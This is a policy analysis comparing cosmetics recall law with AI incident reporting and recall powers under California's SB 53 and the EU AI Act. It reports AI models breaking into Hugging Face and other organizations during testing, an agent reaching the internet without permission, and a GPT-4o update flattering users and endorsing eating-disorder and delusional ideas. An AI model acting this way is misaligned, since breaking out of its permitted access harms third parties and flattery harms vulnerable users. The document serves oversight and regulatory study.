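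Models can also be more dangerous during testing than after release. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. When it later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to keep using their most capable models internally before releasing them, often with fewer safeguards, so they want reporting laws to focus more on unreleased models.

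SB 53 partly covers this period, because it applies to frontier models whether or not their developers have released them. If the models had injured someone at Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had to report it. OpenAI did not have to report the July incident because it did not reach the level of harm at which the law requires a report.

### California's response, August to November 2026

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack. Only he can sue for penalties under SB 53, so he could in principle interpret the deception category differently from Snow. He could also consider whether OpenAI had followed its own published safety framework, which the law requires even when an incident is not reportable.

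State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the stricter bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the incident. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." Some of the law's definitions were designed to be updated, but its definition of a critical safety incident was not.

Newsom took up that definition on 18 September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise him on four possible changes to state law:

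- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories for periodic audits;
- having such verifiers check the developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as those that large developers had recently reported.

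The last item would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, if the legislature adopted it. But a definition based on recent incidents may not cover the next one if it looks different. For example, a stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone is not obviously a loss-of-control incident.

The White House's new AI task force also said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and it put a defense official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process, as Hoefer recounts. It had no statute requiring such disclosures.

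California published its recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include:

- more incident reporting;
- safety standards set by the state, with independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- plans for shutting down models, and a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
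- a power to limit the use of AI models to design their own successors.

These proposals have not changed what developers must report, and the announcement does not include a new definition of a reportable incident. If another model broke into a company and nobody was hurt, its developer could give the same reasons for not telling the state. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation that month, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California may have limited time to act, because the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress, would stop states from adding new incident-reporting duties.

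## Withdrawing an AI model: the GPT-4o rollback and the EU's recall power

California may soon seek the power to shut down an AI model in an emergency. Developers can already do this if the model runs on their own servers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI went back to an earlier version within about five days of starting the update. It made these decisions itself. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask developers to withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine those that refuse.

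### How the update went wrong

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year since the model's launch. Each update combined many small changes to how the model was trained. That training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and the developer scores them using a set of reward signals, then adjusts the model to produce more responses like those that scored well.

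The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

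An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may like being told that a bad business plan is brilliant but regret it six months later.

### What the tests and trials missed

Before OpenAI released the update, it ran automated tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in a small trial comparing it with the old version. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and no test used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

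The only warning came from the experienced staff who spend time talking to each new OpenAI model. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed these doubts and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it largely measured what users liked, and the same kind of approval had helped make the model sycophantic. The testers' impressions were more informative, though that is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

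A small trial can also miss rare but serious harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If all of them had received the update and it had seriously harmed one in 100,000 (a hypothetical rate), about 5,000 people would have been harmed. A trial with 10,000 users would have had roughly a 90% chance of including none of those people.

### Complaints and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it prominently. It also explained too little in the release notes about what was different, so users had to work out for themselves that the model had changed.

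Many did so quickly. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones, and says that AI experts and former executives were also concerned. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a case reported by Bloomberg in which ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

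That user was testing the model and knew what a bad answer looked like. Someone who really had an eating disorder might have found the answer comforting and given it a thumbs-up, whereas someone who loses hair after using a conditioner at least knows that something is wrong. People the flattery annoyed or alarmed were therefore probably more likely to complain than people it harmed.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. On 29 April, chief executive Sam Altman posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it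 for paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

Few product recalls are as fast as the GPT-4o rollback. OpenAI did not need to find its customers or persuade them to return anything, and nobody could keep using the withdrawn version in ChatGPT by ignoring the announcement.

### What OpenAI promised to change

On 2 May OpenAI published its longer account of the episode, which included several changes to how it would release models:

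- It would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

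These are sensible responses, especially the decision to let a tester's doubts hold up a release. But they were voluntary, and outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI kept to them. The company acknowledged that its tests would never catch everything and that it would learn about some problems only from real use. This is a good argument for post-market monitoring, but OpenAI did this monitoring itself and published its own account of how well it had worked.

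### GPT-4o after the rollback

The rollback removed one update but left GPT-4o in use. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide on 11 April, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Raine died two weeks before the company finished releasing the update, so the suit concerns the model as it was before the fault that OpenAI corrected. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, several of them also about suicides. These are allegations, but they show that returning to an earlier version makes a model safer only with respect to the fault the developer has noticed.

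When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given how many people use ChatGPT, that could have been hundreds of thousands of people.

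It is hard to know how much weight to give these objections. Some people had good reasons to prefer GPT-4o, such as liking how it wrote. Others may have been attached to it because it agreed with them so readily, and a regulator could not easily tell from a complaint which group the person belonged to. Counting protests would measure the model's benefits about as unreliably as counting injury reports measures its harms.

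### Recalling a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents, and customers use it over the internet. The developer can therefore roll it back, limit what it does or switch it off for every customer of that service. Claire's, by contrast, could only ask parents to return makeup that was already in their homes.

Withdrawing a model is less disruptive when the developer has another to put in its place. In April 2025 OpenAI had an earlier version ready, so people could carry on using ChatGPT. If it had found a fault in every version, it would have had to choose between leaving a faulty model running and cutting off hundreds of millions of people. Some of them would have been in the middle of a job, and others might have depended on the model for emotional support. Businesses also build hosted models into their own products, so a sudden withdrawal could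 break software whose users have never heard of the model. Recalling a conditioner is less disruptive because customers can usually buy another brand the same day.

The developer's control over a hosted model also makes the model harder to investigate after it is withdrawn. The FDA can buy a suspect face powder and test it, and Columbia's researchers could still experiment on WEN conditioner years after the complaints. Outsiders can test a withdrawn hosted model only if the developer has kept a copy and lets them use it. Users' saved transcripts can show what the model did, but not how it would answer new questions.

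Above all, hosting leaves the decision to withdraw a model to the developer. OpenAI judged the evidence before release, chose how seriously to take the complaints and decided when to act. It acted quickly, perhaps because the fault was embarrassing, easy to demonstrate and fairly cheap to fix. It would have less incentive to act if a fault were hard to see and customers liked the model as it was.

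### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Its developer can stop offering the download and ask other websites to remove their copies, but cannot retrieve or disable copies that people already have. A recall of baby powder also fails to recover every bottle, but each bottle eventually runs out, while people can copy a model's weights indefinitely.

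The developer must therefore deal with dangerous abilities before it publishes the weights. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which removed about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor's 33%.

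The weights became public on 4 November. During the 12 days before that, Moonshot could presumably still have withdrawn the model if testers had found a serious problem. Since then, anyone with enough computing power has been able to train a copy further, perhaps on the material that Moonshot left out. A delay between offering a hosted model and publishing its weights is useful because it lets the developer learn from real use while a recall is still possible.

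Permanence also has advantages. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, people who objected to its retirement could have kept using it, and researchers could have kept studying it. The parties to the lawsuits could also have tested it without OpenAI's cooperation. But people who wanted to protect vulnerable users from the model would have had no way to withdraw it.

### Incident reports under the EU AI Act

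The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could affect health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. As passed, the act presumed that a model had such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

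*Article 55*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattacks, and track serious incidents. They must report those incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) discusses the act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Serious harm to one person's health is enough, so if a chatbot put users in hospital one at a time by telling them the wrong dose of a medicine, the cases would fall outside SB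 53 but could be reportable in the EU.

The act gives no number of days, so developers look to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The deadlines depend on what happened:

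| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and stolen model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, perhaps because an attack may still be spreading and other organizations may be able to protect themselves if they hear about it in time. The company may also need longer to find out what part its model played in a death.

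The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonably likely connection is enough. This is better than SB 53's rule, under which the deadline runs from when a company "discovers" an incident that may be hard to classify. Under the code, companies must also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, whereas MoCRA requires no such search.

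An initial report must name the model and describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the company's response. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. It can combine similar incidents in one report, so 200 wrong doses would not necessarily require 200 reports. As under MoCRA, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

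The code requires a company to include data on near misses only if they seem connected with a serious incident it is already reporting. These provisions did not clearly require a report when an OpenAI agent reached the internet without permission in May 2026.

The July attack on Hugging Face fits the code better, since the code lists cyberattacks. OpenAI realized on 20 July that its models were responsible, which would have made its report due by 25 July. But the act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks, and under the code, the act's definitions prevail. A company could argue that a breach with limited damage was not a serious incident under the act, even if the code sets a deadline for reporting it.

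The GPT-4o update would also have been a difficult case. An overly agreeable model is not itself an incident. A user becoming seriously ill after ChatGPT endorsed a delusion might be one, but OpenAI would first have had to hear about the illness and connect it with the model. OpenAI did not have to decide whether an incident had occurred, because the duties only began to apply in August 2025.

### What the Commission can do

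The developers' duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them, so until then the Commission depended on their cooperation. The Next Web reports that officials spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and that the company did not agree until June 2026.

Since 2 August 2026 a refusal can lead to a fine. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether the developer is obeying the act, if the information the office has already demanded is insufficient. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the EU's panel of scientific experts. In both cases it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

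The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to it, including its source code. The request must state its legal basis, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Neither the FDA, which has limited access to safety files, nor California has an equivalent power.

The recall power is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer do any of the following:

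- comply with the act's general duties, such as those on documentation;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Oddly, the wording explicitly requires an evaluation before the Commission can request that a risk be reduced, but not before it can request a recall. In practice the Commission would be unwise to demand a recall without an evaluation, because it would have to show that so drastic a step was necessary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes market restrictions such as recalls as the most extreme use of the power.

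These measures are requests under the act, but a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the same fines for breaking the act's rules, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

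### Recalling a model and recalling a cosmetic

The Commission's procedure is looser than the one Congress wrote for the FDA in section 611.

| | FDA and cosmetics | Commission and general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Reasonable probability that the product is adulterated or misbranded and will cause serious harm to health or death | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Kinds of harm | Harm to health | Also harm to safety, fundamental rights or society |
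| Chance to act voluntarily | Required before an order | Optional "structured dialogue" |
| If the company refuses | Court injunction or prosecution | Fine |
| Public announcement | Required for a recall | Not required by Article 93 |

A broad test suits AI models because officials cannot list in advance every way one might do damage. For example, a model could help people commit fraud on a huge scale without injuring anyone. But a vague test also gives developers more to dispute and makes it harder for companies to predict what would lead to a recall. The FDA, by contrast, has to answer a defined question about a product's danger.

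Both procedures encourage a settlement. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during the structured dialogue, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. OpenAI's promises after the rollback were not legally binding. Developers also have a right to be heard before most measures. Article 94 applies the EU's general rules on market surveillance, which normally give a company at least ten working days to comment, although officials can skip this step in an emergency.

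Even a quick case would therefore take much longer than the five days OpenAI needed in 2025. The Commission's recall power, like the FDA's, would be most useful against a company that knew about a problem and refused to act.

The act is less clear about what a recall would require. It defines the term for AI systems, the products that companies build on models, but not for the models themselves. According to *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial website about the act, recalling a system means trying to have it returned, taken out of service or disabled, while withdrawing it means trying to stop it from reaching the market. A developer could disable a hosted model in a day or so, perhaps only for European users. It could stop new downloads of an open-weight model from its own website but could not do much about existing copies. The Commission could hardly fine a developer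 for failing to recall copies it cannot reach, but might fine it for not having assessed the risk before publishing the weights.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began with requests for information. In early September 2026 its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that it had sent them to selected developers of the most advanced models but did not name the developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). She later said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

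In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other organizations. The OpenAI investigation concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model gained unauthorized access to three organizations during testing. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) recounts that both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient.

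Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they could open that month or be delayed until January. Officials want more detail about the breaches, including whether the agents attacked any organization based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information so far and was still assessing the replies.

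The companies may have a strong defense. The AI Act's opening chapter, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, excludes research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the act does not apply.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Agents that break into another company's servers are outside the laboratory, but OpenAI did not intend its models to leave the test environment, so this exception probably does not help the Commission much.

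The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption covered everything before release, the reference to development would have little effect. But Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models, and a company could argue it is not the provider of a model it never meant to offer to anyone.

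This complicates OpenAI's case, because the research model that did most of the damage was never meant for sale. The Commission would have a stronger argument with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, at least if the company knew before the European release that the model had taken part in an attack and did not take that into account.

A recall would have been of little use against the research model, which was not on the market. The Commission could try to fine OpenAI or make it contain its tests better, but if OpenAI appealed, the Commission would have to persuade the Court of Justice that the act applies inside a laboratory. The United States may also retaliate. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs in the summer of 2026, after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law.

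## Where the cosmetics cases match the AI cases and where they differ

A recall power is useful only if officials learn about a harm in time to act. The table compares the two main cosmetics cases with the two main AI cases on six factors that affect whether officials learn in time.

| | WEN conditioner | Claire's makeup | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did users notice harm? | Yes | No | Some did | The victim noticed, but was not a user |
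| Could anyone trace it to the product? | Nobody established a cause | Laboratories found asbestos, but no known injuries | Yes, within days | Yes, after about ten days |
| Who held the data? | The companies | Outside and government laboratories | OpenAI | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Did the product stay the same after sale? | Apparently | Yes, though lots differed | No | The main model was never on sale |
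| Was the harm reversible? | Probably, for most people | Not if it led to cancer | The update was, but perhaps not its effects | Partly |
| Could a regulator interpret it and act? | Poorly | Slowly, with no recall power | No regulator took part | California had no power to act |

### Noticing harm and tracing it

People who use cosmetics are fairly good at noticing harm, because they put the product on their own bodies. Someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice may also feel ill, but could easily blame the medicine or the original illness. GPT-4o's flattery was even harder to recognize as harmful. Like the asbestos in Claire's makeup, it could hurt customers while they were happy with the product.

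AI can also harm people who never chose to use it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) separates the "users" of an AI system, usually the organizations that buy it, from the "subjects" they use it on. If an employer's software misreads a job application, the rejected applicant may not know the software exists. Hugging Face was neither a user nor a subject of the models that attacked it. A reporting duty like MoCRA's, which depends on complaints to the company, would therefore miss much of the harm from AI even if every customer complained.

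The same report describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defense in drug regulation, because they can refuse to recommend or pay for a medicine they distrust. Doctors don't prescribe conditioner and rarely prescribe chatbots, so cosmetics are a better guide than drugs to how much help an AI regulator can expect from outsiders.

Harm from an AI product can be difficult to trace because several companies may have helped make the product. A pharmacy's chatbot might run on one company's model, which a second company has adapted and a third has built into an app. The AI Now Institute considers this a serious obstacle to monitoring, since investigators have to work out where the fault arose. Cosmetics law deals with the problem by making the company named on the label responsible. But someone using the pharmacy's chatbot may see only the pharmacy's name, not the names of the other companies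 involved.

Once investigators know which model was involved, they can have much better evidence than the FDA had about WEN. A transcript records exactly what the chatbot told the user. A developer that has kept both the old and new versions of a model can ask each the same question a thousand times and compare the answers within hours. Columbia's researchers spent up to 14 weeks applying conditioner to mice and still could not establish a cause. But if a user stopped taking a medicine after a chatbot encouraged him to, investigators would still have to ask whether he would have stopped anyway, much as those investigating WEN had to ask whether its customers would have lost their hair anyway.

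### Usage logs and their privacy cost

In both industries the company holds most of the data, but an AI developer can hold far more of it. A conditioner's maker has complaints and sales figures, while the developer of a hosted model can know how many people used it each day, which version they had and what was in every conversation. This is the main way AI is easier to monitor than cosmetics. The FDA had no count of WEN users, but OpenAI could have counted the people who received the GPT-4o update.

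The advantage disappears for open-weight models. Their developers may be able to count downloads, but they cannot see what people do with the copies.

Reading chat logs also intrudes on users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and things they have told nobody else. If they thought company staff or officials might read those conversations, some would stop asking for help, perhaps including the people a safety team would most want to find.

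A developer can reduce the intrusion by having a program search the logs and letting staff read only the conversations it flags. This helps less than one might expect when the harm is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves an injury, and the program catches every such case but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Staff would then read about 100 private conversations for each injury they found. (These figures are invented, and a better program would do better.)

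Officials don't need the conversations for most purposes. A developer could give them totals, such as the number of users of each version and the number of suspected injuries, and release individual transcripts only for a specific investigation. Officials would have to trust the developer's counts unless an auditor could check them.

Requiring AI developers to keep logs could also give them a commercial advantage. The FDA delayed regulating genetic tests sold directly to consumers, and by the time it acted, the testing company 23andMe had built a large private database of genetic information. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, uses this case to argue against regulating too late, because the database gave the company an advantage over new competitors. Conversation logs are valuable for training models, so a law that required developers to keep them for safety should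 probably limit their other uses.

### Products that change and harm that lasts

A conditioner that is safe in March is probably still safe in June, unless the company has changed the formula or received a bad batch of an ingredient. The same cannot be assumed of a hosted model. The AI Now Institute calls a drug "a fixed object" and many AI systems "inherently variable", because developers update them often and the data they work with change.

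Regulators who approve products in advance have had difficulty with AI that changes after approval. The FDA had authorized 692 medical devices that use AI by October 2023, but at first it approved only those with "locked" algorithms, according to Sharkey. That kept the device on the market identical to the one the agency had reviewed, but also ruled out improvements learned from use. The FDA has since been working on rules that cover a device throughout its life.

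Frequent changes to a model make reports about it harder to interpret. If complaints about three versions arrive under one product name, a fault in one version may look like a low rate of trouble in all three. Any report therefore needs to identify the version, as a report about a face powder needs the lot number.

Because a developer can change a hosted model, the product is also easy to fix, but the fix does not help people the model has already hurt. OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o within days but could not undo decisions people had made on the advice of the flattering version. No one can make Hugging Face's private data private again now that an intruder has seen it. Injuries from cosmetics vary just as much in whether they last, since lost hair often grows back and mesothelioma does not go away.

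### Whether the regulator can interpret and act

Most cosmetics recalls are for microbial contamination, a problem officials understand well. The Regulatory Review's *A New Era of Cosmetics Safety Regulation* summarizes a study by Venkatesh and colleagues, who found 334 voluntary recalls of cosmetic dermatology products between 2011 and 2023, covering 77 million units. Microbial contamination accounted for 76.8% of them. A laboratory can grow the microbes, count them and compare the count with a standard. The WEN case was harder because there was no agreed test for whatever might have been causing the hair loss.

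AI incidents are mostly more like WEN. Officials have no standard test for whether a model is too agreeable or too willing to deceive its developer, and developers are still working on such tests. The agencies concerned are also small. The AI Now Institute gives the FDA's budget as $7.2 billion in 2024, while the Federal Trade Commission, which has done much of the enforcement against AI companies under existing law, had $430 million in 2023 for all its work. But the FDA's cosmetics program gets only a small part of the FDA's budget. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA had no plan for matching its staff's skills to its new duties under MoCRA.

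The FDA can now order a cosmetics recall, but a US regulator that fully understood an AI incident might still have to ask the developer for a fix rather than order one.

### How long detection takes

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the share of injuries that reach the regulator. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose a product has 1 million users and injures one in 10,000 of them each month, which makes 100 injuries a month. The regulator starts to investigate when it has received ten reports. The time this takes, in months, is

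reports needed ÷ (users × monthly injury rate × share of injuries reported).

| Share of injuries reported | Reports a month | Time to ten reports | Injuries by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.6 | About 17 months | About 1,700 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 month | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | About 3 days | 10 |

The 0.6% is the ratio of reports to the FDA about WEN to complaints to the company, and it serves here only as an example of a low reporting rate. The times are averages, and at the lowest reporting rate, chance alone could easily make the wait five months longer or shorter.

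The last column does not depend on the number of users. If the product had 100 million users instead of 1 million, and the same 0.6% of injuries reached the regulator, ten reports would arrive in about five days, but about 1,700 people would still have been hurt first. A common fault in a popular chatbot can therefore come to light very quickly without any fewer people being hurt. Only better reporting or a lower threshold for investigating reduces the number of people injured before the regulator notices.

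A low threshold can also cause false alarms when the injury has other causes. Suppose another 300 users a month develop the same symptom for unrelated reasons and report it at the same 0.6% rate. The regulator would then receive its ten reports in about four months if the product was harmful and in under six months if it was harmless, so it could hardly tell which was true. If the regulator could see every case and knew the usual rate, it would find 400 cases in the first month for a harmful product when it expected about 300, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

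Usage logs could help with this. If a developer examined the conversations of a random 1% of its million users, it would expect to find one injury a month, compared with 0.6 reports a month in the slow case. Publicity also doesn't affect a random sample, and the developer knows how many users the sample covers. But this method only finds injuries that show up in conversations, and someone hospitalized after following a chatbot's advice may never mention it to the chatbot.

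The slow case also depends on the product staying the same for 17 months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that pace, a company could release and replace a harmful version before a regulator relying on a trickle of reports had any reason to look at it.

### Harm that is catastrophic the first time

The calculation assumes that a society can tolerate the first ten injuries. That assumption fails if the first injury is a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone release a dangerous pathogen. Even if everyone reported it within the hour and the regulator acted on a single report, the deaths would already have happened.

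A clean record beforehand would offer little reassurance. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance each month of contributing to a disaster like this (again an invented figure), it would have a nearly 99% chance of getting through the first year without one. If officials knew only that nothing had happened in twelve months, they could rule out only a monthly risk above about 22%, at the commonly used 95% confidence level, and no government would accept a risk anywhere near that high.

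As with asbestos, officials have to look for the hazard instead of waiting for harm. For AI, that means testing models for dangerous abilities, checking their safeguards and collecting reports of near misses, which are likely to be more common than disasters. None of these strictly requires a license, but if testing shows that a model is too dangerous to release, somebody needs the authority to block it.

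### The case for approval before release

The AI Now Institute considers premarket approval potentially the strongest point for a regulator to intervene. A drug company can't earn anything from a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so the company has the most reason to cooperate before approval. Once sales begin, the agency has weaker powers and a worse record. The institute contrasts premarket approval with the situation in AI, where large companies can treat fines as an ordinary business expense.

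Approval also moves the burden of proof to the manufacturer, which has to show that its product is safe. Under post-market monitoring, the public or an agency has to show that the product did harm. The cosmetics cases support the institute on this point. If the PFAS in makeup had needed approval, companies would have had to produce the safety evidence that the FDA often could not find, or leave those ingredients out.

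The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who advised on the report, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. Regulation could similarly add to what is known about AI, since developers have limited commercial reason to publish research on what is wrong with their models.

The best examples in favor of requiring approval before sale come from the history of drug regulation. After the medicine elixir sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, many of them children, Congress required companies in the 1938 Act to show the FDA that new drugs were safe before selling them. A generation later the FDA declined to approve thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that other countries had allowed and that caused severe birth defects. Monitoring works badly for products like thalidomide, because the mothers felt no injury when they took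 it and the harm to their babies was irreversible.

The AI Now Institute stops short of recommending an "FDA for AI", which it calls a blunt metaphor, and the experts it consulted did not always agree, according to its earlier memo on the same project. The institute's main reservation is about general-purpose models. An official can check whether a program that reads X-rays finds tumors, but nobody can list everything that people will do with a chatbot, so testing the whole model for safety and usefulness may be impossible. The institute thinks approval fits particular applications better and that the underlying models might need different rules, perhaps like those for risks to the financial system.

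This is a major concession, because the worst risks come from the general models. But a regulator could test for a few specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, without predicting every use. If approval covered only those dangers, problems like flattery would be left to monitoring after release.

The idea has had some unexpected supporters. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI. In May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying a process that would require companies to prove models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). But the order Trump signed in June ruled out a licensing requirement. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record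 Straight* (2026) reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, cited that clause to reassure people who feared an FDA for AI.

### The case for acting after release

Even after a drug has gone through three phases of trials, Sharkey writes, relatively little is known about how it will affect the much larger and more varied population that goes on to take it. Doctors and regulators learn a lot of this only once the drug is on sale. She thinks the FDA should respond to AI by shifting some of its effort from premarket approval to surveillance afterward.

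Regulators who do not yet understand a technology may also write the wrong rules. Sharkey's example is fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure. When it was new, nobody knew enough about the dangers to groundwater and health to design good rules, and hasty ones might have held back the technology or locked in mistakes. She would rely on lawsuits during such a period, because injured people come forward and courts bring out information that regulators can later use.

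The WEN litigation partly supports her argument, since it revealed the companies' complaint records but did not settle what caused the hair loss. Lawsuits over a catastrophe would be inadequate as well as slow, because no company could pay for the damage.

Sharkey's argument also leaves room for approval before sale. She is writing mainly about medical products, which the FDA reviews before sale, and she wants to change the balance between that review and surveillance afterward. Her surveillance would start from a file of trial results, which AI monitoring in the United States mostly lacks.

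Approval also has drawbacks. One example is sunscreen, which US law treats as a drug. In an article summarized by The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Carolyn Zaccaro blames the FDA's review process for stalling American sunscreen for more than two decades, with no new ingredient approved since 1999. She accepts that strict review can make products safer. But if it leaves people with sunscreens they dislike, some will go without, and the resulting extra skin cancers will not appear in any adverse event report.

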